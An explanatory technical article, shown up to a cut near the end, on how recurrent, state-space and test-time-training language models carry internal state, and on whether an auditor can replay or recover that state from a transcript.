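# Recurrent, state-space and test-time-training models: when a transcript does not fix the model's state

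## What a language model keeps between tokens

A language model is a program that continues a text one piece, or token, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and ordinary software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model keeps information between tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. Transformers, the design behind most language models of the past several years, keep a separate record for each token. Recurrent models, which include state-space models, keep a fixed-size block of numbers and rewrite it at every step. Test-time-training models also change some of their own parameters while they run.

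People who review a model's conduct often assume that they can work out how it would behave next from a transcript and the model's name. For a model that carries a compressed state or adjusts its own weights, this is true only if the transcript and name determine that state and those weights.

### Tokens, weights and sampling

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. A language model takes in a sequence of these numbers and outputs a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It computes this distribution using its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers arranged in layers. Most parameters stop changing when training ends, and these are called slow weights. Fast weights are parameters that the model itself updates while it processes input. When people say that two servers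 run "the same model", they mean that both hold the same slow weights.

Sampling is the step that picks one token from the distribution. Software can always pick the most likely token, but developers usually allow some randomness. Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3-Flash* recommends a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 for that model. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. The top-p setting limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. With such settings, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. An auditor can hope to know only the distribution in advance, but the log records which token was drawn, so this randomness doesn't undermine the auditor's assumption.

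A server handles each request in two phases, described in *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a paper on caching for models with recurrent layers. During prefill, the serving software processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces one token per pass through the model, and each token depends on everything before it. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory traffic limits decode. The speed of decode therefore depends largely on how much stored data each step has to move, and the two kinds of memory differ in that amount.

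### A cache that grows and a state that does not

In a transformer, only the attention layers connect one token with another. For each token, an attention layer computes a key, used for matching, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. When a new token arrives, the layer computes a query from it, compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and blends their values according to how well the keys match. The old keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in the KV cache, which has one entry per past token. The cache gives the layer direct access to any earlier point in the text. However, the Qwen Team (2026) notes in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* that the computation full attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, and the cache grows in proportion to the length.

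A recurrent layer instead keeps a single matrix of numbers, the recurrent state, in each of its heads (units that work side by side within the layer). For each new token, the layer fades the matrix's old contents somewhat, writes in the token's contribution, and then reads its output from the matrix. The exact formula varies between designs. The matrix is the same size after ten tokens as after a hundred thousand. In the common designs, a short filter also runs over the last few inputs before they reach the matrix. Wang and Wang point out that the contents of this filter's window are part of the layer's state too, so a saved copy that leaves them out is incomplete.

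*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives memory sizes for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. One state checkpoint, a saved copy of the recurrent state at one position in the text, takes about 49 MiB. That is roughly 1,500 times the size of the KV cache entry for one token, which takes about 32 KiB.

That ratio compares a state that summarizes the entire text with the KV cache's record of a single token. The cache grows with the text and matches the state in size after about 1,500 tokens, or two or three pages of English. At 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 3 GiB, while the state still takes up 49 MiB. The ratio is nonetheless the right comparison for an engineer who wants to be able to return to any given token, because each return point takes 32 KiB in the cache and 49 MiB as a saved state.

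State size does not simply follow parameter count. Wang and Wang list 49.1 MiB for both the 4-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and 146.8 MiB for the 27-billion-parameter version. Even a fixed-size state can take significant time to update. In *ReplaySSM*, Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026) studied Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA in which every recurrent layer holds 4 MiB of state per conversation. Each decode step loads that state and writes it back, but only loads the KV cache. With 256 conversations running at once, state updates took more time than any other part of decoding until the text reached about 100,000 tokens. Operators therefore have a reason to store the state in lower-precision number formats or to write it less often.

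### Why a recurrent state cannot be rolled back

Suppose a user goes back and edits a message 3,000 tokens into a conversation of 5,000. The server drops the last 2,000 entries from the attention layers' KV cache and continues from there. Each recurrent layer has only one state, which blends all 5,000 tokens, so its state at token 3,000 no longer exists unless someone saved a copy.

This problem arises constantly in serving software, even when nobody edits anything. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them in one pass, and the server discards those that fail. Liou and colleagues explain that, for an attention layer, the server discards tokens by moving a pointer back to the last accepted entry. The recurrent update has no inverse that is quick to compute, so vLLM, a widely used open-source serving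 program, stores a separate snapshot of the state for every drafted token and then keeps the one for the last accepted token.

The same limit applies to prefix caching, in which a server reuses its work on an opening that two requests share, such as a long system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the earlier turns of a chat. KV entries can be reused at practically any point, but a recurrent state can be reused only at the few positions where the server saved it. Wang and Wang report that vLLM by default saves states at multiples of 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and 1,568 tokens for Falcon-H1-7B. Liu and colleagues report that SGLang, another open-source serving program, saves one every 8,192 tokens. Saving the state at every token of a 10,000-token prompt would take close to 480 GiB for the small Qwen model. Nearly all of a model's states during a conversation therefore last for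 only one step, and an auditor who later wants to know the state at some token in the middle will usually have to reconstruct it.

### Which released models carry a recurrent state

A state of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, so a model that relies on it alone gets worse at exact recall. Most developers who use recurrent layers therefore build hybrid models, which combine them with attention layers. According to the Qwen Team, the recurrent layers handle most of the text efficiently, and the occasional attention layers let the model look up a particular token.

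Besides saving computing resources, recurrent layers may improve a model's performance. The Qwen Team trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text. The first used full attention in every layer. In the second, three of every four layers could attend only to a window of 128 tokens, and in the third, those three layers were recurrent. Their average scores on nine benchmarks were 49.9%, 51.2% and 53.8%, respectively. The recurrent hybrid beat full attention on eight of the benchmarks and lost on one, a programming test. The team was measuring its own design, and it cautions that the results do not show which component produced which gain. Still, the results help explain why the design has spread well beyond research prototypes.

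Liou and colleagues list Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash among the production models of this type. The developers' own documents support this, in varying detail. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the successors to Nemotron 3 as hybrids of Mamba and transformer layers, built from the earlier models' weights. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, announced K3 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on the company's own recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, and acknowledged that this layer makes conventional prefix caching harder (Kimi, 2026). Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3-Flash mentions only a mixture of "linear" and sparse attention. Linear attention is a recurrent layer in the sense used here, since it maintains a fixed-size state. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* and *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs*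 (2026) both identify the model's linear attention as Kimi Delta Attention.

*dQwen3.5* (2026) gives the layer counts for the Qwen3.5 sizes. The 4-billion-parameter model has 24 recurrent layers, so each accounts for about 2 MiB of the 49 MiB checkpoint.

| Model | Recurrent layer type | Recurrent and attention layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 24 and 8 | *dQwen3.5* |
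| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated DeltaNet | three to one | Qwen Team |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mamba-2 | five to one | Liou and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 and 24 | Kimi |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi Delta Attention | 34 and 11 | Raschka |
| Falcon-H1 | Mamba-2 | both kinds side by side in every block | Wang and Wang |

The list also includes IBM's Granite 4.0-H models, which use Mamba-2 as their recurrent layer. Recurrent layers outnumber attention layers by about three to one or more in every model in the table except Falcon-H1, which has both kinds throughout. Outsiders can count the layers because all of these models have open weights. For a closed model, an auditor depends on what the developer discloses and cannot tell from the model's name alone whether it has a recurrent state.

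### What "visible" means

A transcript is the full sequence of a model's input and output text tokens in one run. It starts with the system prompt and includes the user's messages, any documents or search results that software inserted, and the model's answers. It also includes the reasoning tokens that many models write before they answer, if the developer logs them, because these tokens can affect everything that comes after. For example, Kimi warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't pass the model's earlier thinking back to it.

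Visible tokens are all the tokens in the developer's full log, including any the user never saw. Withholding logged reasoning tokens from the user is therefore a separate problem from a log that doesn't fix the model's state, and the developer could solve it by sharing the log.

The server keeps the recurrent state in memory, as it does the KV cache. The state is not a token, so the transcript does not include it. An auditor who has only the transcript must compute the state.

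## How recurrent layers and test-time training write the state

To compute a recurrent state from a transcript, an auditor needs the exact rule each layer uses to update its matrix at every token. These rules differ mainly in whether the layer clears old content before it writes. Test-time training changes a model's weights instead of a state, but in its simplest form it performs the same calculation as a recurrent layer.

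### The Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet updates

Like an attention layer, a recurrent layer uses its slow weights to turn each token's input into a key, a value and a query. A Mamba-2 layer then multiplies the value and the key together and adds the result to its matrix. In the notation of Liou and colleagues, the state S after token t and the layer's output o are:

```
S_t = a_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T
o_t = S_t q_t
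```

The decay factor a_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token, and it shrinks everything already in the matrix. Each entry of the matrix v_t k_t^T is one number from the value times one number from the key. To read, the layer multiplies the state by the query, which returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query and how much it has decayed.

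Two tokens with similar keys write to the same part of the matrix, and a later read returns a mixture of their values. Gated DeltaNet reduces this interference by erasing what the state holds along a key before it writes there:

```
S_t = a_t S_(t-1) (I - b_t k_t k_t^T) + b_t v_t k_t^T
```

Here I is the identity matrix, and the write strength b_t is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. If the key has length 1, the bracketed term removes a fraction b_t of whatever the state holds in the key's direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. Liou and colleagues rewrite the update in a form that shows what the layer does:

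```
u_t = b_t (v_t - a_t S_(t-1) k_t)
S_t = a_t S_(t-1) + u_t k_t^T
```

The layer looks up what the faded state returns for this key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes a fraction of the difference. The second line has the same form as the Mamba-2 update, but the quantity the layer writes depends on what the state already contained. Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, also corrects old content before it writes.

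RWKV-7, a recurrent language model that Peng and colleagues introduced in 2025, loosens this rule further. According to *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026), it uses one key to choose what to remove and another to choose where to insert. Its gates are vectors, so different parts of the state can decay at different rates, whereas Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet multiply a head's whole matrix by one decay factor. It also computes its write strengths from the context.

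### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the key (1, 0) stands for a cup's location. In each value, the first number stands for "pantry" and the second for "bedroom". The first token puts the cup in the pantry, the second concerns something else, and the third moves the cup to the bedroom. The state starts at zero, and the decay factor is 0.5 throughout. For Gated DeltaNet, the write strength is 1, its maximum, so the layer erases completely. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

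| Token | Key | Value | Mamba-2 state | Gated DeltaNet state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 0 / 0 0 | 4 0 / 0 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 0 / 0 2 | 2 0 / 0 2 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 6) | 1 0 / 6 1 | 0 0 / 6 1 |

At the second token, both layers halve the 4 to 2 and write the new value in the other column. At the third token, whose key matches the first token's, both halve the matrix again. Mamba-2 then adds the new value to what remains in the first column, while Gated DeltaNet clears that column before writing the new value.

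The layer looks up the cup's location with the query (1, 0), which picks out the first column. Mamba-2 returns (1, 6), so a trace of "pantry" remains. Gated DeltaNet returns (0, 6). With a write strength of 0.5 at the third token, it would have erased half of the old value, written half of the new one, and returned (0.5, 3).

Kim and Kothari use a similar example, an object that moves from a pantry to a bedroom, to argue that a useful memory has to revise facts as well as keep them. The formulas don't guarantee this, because the slow weights choose the keys, values and write strengths. Ordinary training rewards predicting the next token, which may rarely require an old fact. Kim and Kothari therefore trained existing models on simulated events and asked questions at least 4,096 tokens after the relevant event. For LaCT-760M, a model with nonlinear fast weights, accuracy on BABILong (questions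 about facts scattered through long texts) was 31.1%, against 25.6% after training on the events alone. For DeltaNet-1.3B, the difference was about one point, which could be chance. They note that the gains may come from practice at answering questions rather than from the delay. In either case, they did not change the update rule, so an auditor who knows only the architecture and its formulas doesn't know what a given text will leave in the state.

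### One gradient step gives the delta rule

Imagine the state as a very small model whose only task is to return the right value for a key. Call its weight matrix W, so that its prediction for a key k is Wk. Half the squared error is a natural measure of how wrong the prediction is:

```
loss(W) = 1/2 |Wk - v|^2
```

The gradient of this loss with respect to W is (Wk - v)k^T. One step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate, written eta:

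```
W_new = W - eta (Wk - v) k^T
      = W (I - eta k k^T) + eta v k^T
```

This is the delta rule, and substituting the faded state a_t S_(t-1) for W and the write strength b_t for eta gives the Gated DeltaNet update exactly. At every token, a Gated DeltaNet layer therefore shrinks its weights a little and then takes one training step on one example. For a key of length 1, the new prediction is (1 - eta)Wk + eta v, which is why a write strength of 1 completely replaced the old location in the earlier example.

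Mamba-2 corresponds to a cruder loss, the negative inner product of the prediction and the value, which falls as the two line up. The gradient of that loss, -v k^T, does not depend on W, so the step adds the same amount whatever the state already holds and erases nothing.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) relates several other layers to the squared-error loss. Linear attention results if every gradient uses the weights from the start of the sequence instead of the current ones. Standard attention can also be related to this loss if the inner model is a statistical estimator with no fixed set of parameters.

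When the inner model is linear, its fast weights are the same thing as a recurrent state. Qwen3.5 already updates fast weights by gradient steps at every token, although its developers describe the layer as a form of attention. Replay is the same problem whether the matrix is called fast weights or a recurrent state, because the formula computes the final matrix from the starting matrix, the slow weights and the tokens in order.

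### What a nonlinear inner model changes

Many designs use a multilayer perceptron (MLP) as the inner model instead of a single matrix. An MLP is a small network of two or more matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Its weights still count as a state because they are a fixed-size block of numbers that the layer rewrites as it reads. However, the gradient for one matrix now passes through the nonlinear function and the other matrices, and it depends on the current weights in a complicated way.

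A Mamba-2 state equals an older checkpoint, after decay, plus a sum of the writes since then. Liou and colleagues use this fact, which lets software process a run of tokens together and get the same result as processing them one by one, apart from floating-point rounding. A nonlinear inner model generally doesn't allow this, because the software needs the weights after one token before it can compute the gradient for the next.

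Nonlinear memories can also use optimizers other than plain gradient descent. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes updates with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one. The layer then has to keep a second block of numbers, as large as the fast weights, between updates. A state checkpoint that saved the fast weights but not the momentum would give wrong results from the next update onward.

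### From TTT layers to TTT-E2E

Four designs from 2024 to 2026 put test-time training into language models. They differ in which weights they update and how often, as the table shows. Each transformer block contains an attention layer and an MLP, and three of the designs update the weights of these ordinary MLPs.

| Design | Weights that change | Loss for the update | Tokens per update | When the weights reset |
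|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers (2024) | A small inner model in each TTT layer | Squared error in predicting a value from its key | One, or a small batch such as 16 | For each new sequence |
| TTT-E2E (December 2025) | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | Next-token prediction | About 1,000 | For each new sequence |
| In-Place TTT (April 2026) | Last matrix of the MLP in every sixth layer | Inner product with a target built from upcoming tokens | 512 to 1,024 work best | At each document boundary |
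| TTT-NTP (June 2026) | Last matrix of the MLP in six or seven layers | Inner product in training, squared error in use | 1,024 in training, one update per prompt in use | After each answer |

Sun, Li and colleagues introduced TTT layers in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) as a replacement for attention layers. Slow weights turn each token's input into a key, a value and a query. The inner model, usually an MLP, predicts the value from the key, and the layer takes a gradient step on the squared error. The layer then feeds the query through the updated inner model to get its output. Each TTT layer has its own loss and fast weights. Ordinary training sets the slow weights and the weights with which the inner model starts every new sequence.

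Updating the weights one token at a time is slow on hardware built for parallel work. One remedy is to group tokens into batches of, say, 16 and compute all the gradients in a batch from the weights at its start. According to *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, such small batches often use less than 5% of a processor's arithmetic capacity. Later designs therefore use batches of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

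Tandon and colleagues tested a later version of these layers, by Zhang and colleagues, that adds sliding-window attention. In this kind of attention, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. At 760 million parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens, the later version had a next-token loss of 2.818, compared with 2.827 for the same kind of transformer without test-time training. The gain is small but well above the 0.001 that Tandon and colleagues regard as noise. In their larger tests, with 3-billion-parameter models, its performance got worse relative to full attention as the context grew towards 128,000 tokens.

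Titans, by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, belongs to the same branch. Its memory also learns to predict values from keys, and Kim and Kothari single out its explicit mechanisms for retaining information. Tandon and colleagues also place its successor, Nested Learning, in this family. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* develops a related design, E²-TTT, that works in large chunks but preserves each token's learning rate, momentum and decay. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, it found a hidden passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times longer than the training texts.

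TTT-E2E, the design of Tandon and colleagues, drops the separate task of predicting values from keys. The model trains on the text it is reading with the same next-token loss as in pre-training. After each chunk of about 1,000 tokens, it averages the gradients of the loss and takes one step, then reads the next chunk with the changed weights. Sliding-window attention covers the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model can still use text that has not yet changed its weights. The steps change only MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pre-training.

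The starting weights need to be trained for test-time updates. Conventional training makes a model good at predicting text with its weights fixed, but a few gradient steps may not improve it. Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the test-time updates during training too, and adjusted the starting weights to lower the loss measured during those updates. In a toy model without attention, this brought the loss close to that of a model with full attention. Test-time updates from conventionally trained weights barely helped.

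During generation, the model also learns from its own output by taking a gradient step on each chunk of new tokens once the chunk is full. Those tokens are in the transcript, so a replay can repeat the step.

The main experiment used models of 3 billion parameters trained on 164 billion tokens. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention by a steady margin at context lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, each combined with sliding-window attention, fell behind as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed the prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention. Not all of TTT-E2E's advantage in loss comes from learning during use, because the advantage appears even in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, when the two models perform the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because TTT-E2E's weights only have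 to suit the current chunk, which is an easier task.

Compression weakens exact recall. When Tandon and colleagues hid a number in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention retrieved it 86% of the time, while TTT-E2E and the Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models each retrieved it 5% of the time. Training TTT-E2E was also 3.4 times slower than training with full attention at a context of 8,000 tokens, which they call a significant limitation.

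TTT-E2E's performance at long contexts depends on the size of its state. In a 760-million-parameter model with 24 layers, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep pace with full attention. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve brought little further improvement. The state in that model contains 88 million numbers, about five times as many as in a variant that updated small MLPs in every layer. Because the state consists of ordinary MLP layers, standard software can split it across several processors.

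### In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP

TTT-E2E needs training that prepares the model for the updates. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) set out to add fast weights to existing models. The MLP in most current transformers has three matrices. Two process the input, and the third, the down-projection, turns the result into the output. In-Place TTT freezes the first two and updates the down-projection.

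For each chunk, the model first computes its outputs with the current down-projection, W. It then builds a target for every position from the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) of upcoming tokens. If Z holds the chunk's intermediate activations and V its targets, one row per token, the update is:

```
W_new = W + eta V^T Z
```

This is a gradient step on the inner-product loss, like Mamba-2's write but without the decay. A target can use later tokens without leaking the tokens the model must predict, because a chunk's writes affect only later chunks. The down-projection returns to its pre-trained values at the end of a document.

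Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without the fast weights, and tested both versions on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks in long synthetic texts. In-Place TTT raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, and from 41.7% to 43.9% at 256,000. At 4,000 tokens, it lowered the score by half a point. At 64,000 tokens, it raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's score by 2.1 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.7.

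Other groups have had less success with the method. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about long chat histories, and accuracy went from 33.4% to 33.6%. They suspected that irrelevant chunks were outweighing the useful ones. When they used the known answers to strengthen the writes from relevant chunks, accuracy rose to 37.8%. Stronger writes from irrelevant chunks pushed it as low as 29.6%.

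Select-TTT scales each chunk's write by an estimate of its relevance to the user's question. The scaling compares every chunk with all the rest, so the fast weights partway through a prompt depend on later text, which complicates replay in a way that the other designs don't. If the question comes last, nobody can compute the intermediate weights without it, and the log has to include which tokens the software treated as the question.

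Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, compared In-Place TTT with their own method, TTT-NTP, after the same amount of further training. On Qwen3-4B, the average RULER score at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens was 81.9 for the released model, 77.7 after further training without fast weights, and 77.3 for In-Place TTT. Most of the drop therefore came from the further training itself, which used 2 billion tokens, compared with 35 billion for Feng and colleagues. The comparison is weak evidence that the fast weights do harm, but it suggests that In-Place TTT's benefits depend heavily on how the model is trained.

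TTT-NTP changes the same matrices but aims at a different target. At each position, it uses the layer's own hidden state at the next position, passed through a learned projection. A hidden state is the vector that represents a token inside the model, and it reflects everything the model has read so far. During training, the model accumulates inner-product writes in chunks of 1,024 tokens. In use, it makes a single larger change before it answers:

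1. The model reads the whole prompt with its original weights and stores the activations and hidden states.
2. Software finds the change to each down-projection that best maps the activations to their targets, using at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt.
3. The model generates the answer with a scaled-down version of that change added to its weights.
4. The software restores the original weights.

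If X holds the activations and Y the targets, now with one column per token, the second step solves this problem:

```
minimize |Y - (W + dW) X|^2 + lambda |dW|^2
```

The method fits thousands of keys and values at once, minimizing the same squared error that the delta rule reduces with one step per token. The lambda term penalizes large changes. When Ouyang and colleagues used the simpler inner-product write instead of this fit and applied it to the whole prompt at once, Llama-3.1-8B's average RULER score fell to 12.6, against 55.8 for the released model, because the most common key directions dominated the change.

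With the full method, that model scored 59.7. Qwen3-4B rose from 81.9 to 86.0, and Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B each gained about three points. With inputs cut to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 25.6% to 31.2% on LongBench-v2, a test of multiple-choice questions about real documents. That test had only 215 questions, so the difference is about a dozen answers. Average scores on general knowledge and common-sense tests changed by less than one point.

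TTT-NTP keeps the KV cache from the first step. While it writes the answer, attention reads cached keys and values that the original weights produced, but the new tokens pass through the changed weights. Running the entire transcript through either set of weights would therefore not reproduce the model's state. An auditor has to know where the prompt ended and repeat the two steps separately.

### Why chunk boundaries matter

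In a chunked design, the model computes every gradient in a chunk using the weights from the start of that chunk. The same tokens can therefore produce different weights if the chunk boundaries differ.

A memory with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, every key is 1, and three tokens have the values 2, 0 and 0. The delta rule moves the weight halfway towards each value in turn, so it becomes 1, then 0.5, then 0.25.

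If the first two tokens share a chunk and their updates are added, both gradients use the starting weight of 0. The first token contributes 1, and the second contributes nothing because a prediction of 0 already matches its value. The third token, in its own chunk, then halves the weight from 1 to 0.5. If the last two tokens share a chunk instead, the first token brings the weight to 1 and each of the others subtracts 0.5, so the weight ends at 0. Three ways of grouping the same tokens therefore give 0.25, 0.5 and 0. TTT-E2E averages the updates in a chunk instead of adding them. With averaging, the two chunked versions end at 0.25 and 0.5, so the grouping still affects the final weight.

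Serving software also processes Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet in chunks, but Tandon and colleagues point out that chunk size in these models affects how well they use the hardware, not what they output. In Gated DeltaNet, each correction depends on the ones before it, so the software solves a small system of equations to compute them all exactly. In the one-number example, this method would return 0.25 for any grouping into chunks, apart from floating-point rounding.

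Chunk boundaries still affect the state in In-Place TTT, even though its gradient doesn't contain the current weights and its writes add up. The boundaries determine which writes are in the weights each token passes through. With chunks of 1,024, token 1,025 passes through weights that include the first chunk's contribution, while token 1,024 does not. Moving the boundary changes the layer's output for the tokens near it. These outputs feed the layers above, which then compute different activations and make different writes.

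Practical safeguards make the state depend even more on where the chunk boundaries fall. For Qwen3-4B, Feng and colleagues scale down any chunk's update that exceeds a set size, so two chunks with updates near the limit can together change the state more than one chunk containing the same tokens. They also calculate each chunk's targets without using tokens from the next chunk. In training, TTT-NTP skips the last token of every chunk because its target would be in the next chunk.

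Parallel processing does not cause these differences. E²-TTT compared its parallel calculation with a strictly sequential one over 65,536 tokens, divided into the same 128 chunks, and the final weights agreed to within two parts in a million. An auditor has to reproduce the division into chunks, which a list of tokens doesn't record.

If the chunk size is fixed and counting starts at the first token, the chunk boundaries are easy to work out, but a single unlogged token at the front would shift every boundary after it. If an answer ends partway through a chunk in TTT-E2E, attention can reach the leftover tokens, but they have not yet changed the weights. A state checkpoint saved then must include those tokens along with the weights, or the next update will use the wrong chunk.

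## Whether past tokens can be recovered from the state

In forward replay, an auditor can compute the model's state by feeding the transcript's tokens through the model again. Backward recovery means working out which tokens produced a saved state, perhaps one taken from a server's memory. People call a state "reconstructible" in both senses, so evidence that a compressed state has lost some of the text can be mistaken for evidence that the text doesn't determine the state.

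### Two histories that end in the same state

In the earlier Gated DeltaNet example, the first token put a cup in the pantry and the third moved it to the bedroom. In a second hypothetical history, the cup starts in the bedroom, so the first token's value is (0, 4) instead of (4, 0). Everything else is the same, including the write strength of 1.

| After token | State if the cup starts in the pantry | State if the cup starts in the bedroom |
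|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 4 0 |
| 2 | 2 0 / 0 2 | 0 0 / 2 2 |
| 3 | 0 0 / 6 1 | 0 0 / 6 1 |

The third token clears the column that held the cup's old location, and the two matrices become equal. Backward recovery now fails, because nothing in the final matrix shows where the cup started. Forward replay still works, since each transcript leads to exactly one matrix. The lost fact also can't affect anything the layer does later, because any further token produces the same update and output after either history.

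The layer's short filter over recent inputs has to match too. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), which studies how to pass states between Qwen3.5 models, notes that this filter affects both what the layer reads from the matrix and what it writes there. In the example, the filter windows match once the first token has dropped out.

A write strength of exactly 1 is an idealization. At 0.9, the first column would end as (0.1, 5.4) in one history and (0, 5.5) in the other, and someone with the exact numbers could still tell them apart. Later tokens shrink that difference through decay and overwriting until the number format can no longer represent it. For the two histories to become indistinguishable in a complete model, the states would have to match in all of its many layers. A hybrid model's KV cache also keeps a separate entry for the first token, so the two histories would almost certainly leave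 different contents in the server's memory as a whole.

### The injectivity proof for transformers

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always lead to different hidden states at the last token. The exceptions are parameter values that random initialization and training have zero probability of reaching.

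Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near each point, so this function is too. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. One parameter setting that gives the prompts different last hidden states rules out the first case. They construct one by making an attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. They then show that gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into a set with none, so training preserves the result. Because a finite vocabulary and context length allow only finitely many prompts, the result holds for every pair at once.

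The theorem depends on these conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with causal attention, at least one attention head per block, and analytic activation functions such as GELU.
- The initial parameters come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- The vocabulary and the context length are finite.
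- The arithmetic uses real numbers with unlimited digits.

Real models don't meet the last condition, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several transformers and found no two that matched. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none collided. They also found no collisions in versions of the models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) likewise found no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models on large sets of prompts, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states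 to next-token distributions, under the same assumptions.

The theorem does not cover recurrent layers, because its proof uses an attention head to separate two prompts. A recurrent layer would need a different construction, which may well exist because the Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet updates also consist largely of analytic functions. Even with such a proof, past tokens might not be recoverable in practice. If a token's contribution halves at every step, it never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but after about 24 steps it is too small to change a 32-bit floating-point number of the contribution's original size.

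### Recovering a prompt from a transformer's hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the hidden state at every position in one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens until one reproduces the observed hidden state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an old transformer, without error. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. It also made no errors on 10-token prompts in 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

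Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method on GPT-2 Small. The method represents each unknown token by a vector that can take any value, adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model produces the observed hidden state, and then tests nearby real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimization steps. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was 27 to 47 times faster.

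With the slower method, an inspector can check whether a recovery has succeeded without having the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens forward and compared the resulting hidden states with the observed ones. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger when any token was wrong than when all were correct.

Both methods work one position at a time, so they can't run on a recurrent state, which has no separate record of each position. A hybrid model's attention layers do keep such a record. Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked KV cache as a natural setting for SIPIT, so a similar search might recover text from a hybrid's cache. Recovering text from the recurrent states alone is much harder.

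### How many tokens a state could hold

A fixed-size state can take only finitely many values, which limits how much text it can distinguish. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, used this to prove a limit on copying. Suppose a model's memory has |S| possible states, and it reads L random tokens from an alphabet of D and then has to repeat them. If it always picks the most likely token, its output depends only on the state it was in when it finished reading. It can therefore copy at most |S| of the D^L possible strings correctly:

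```
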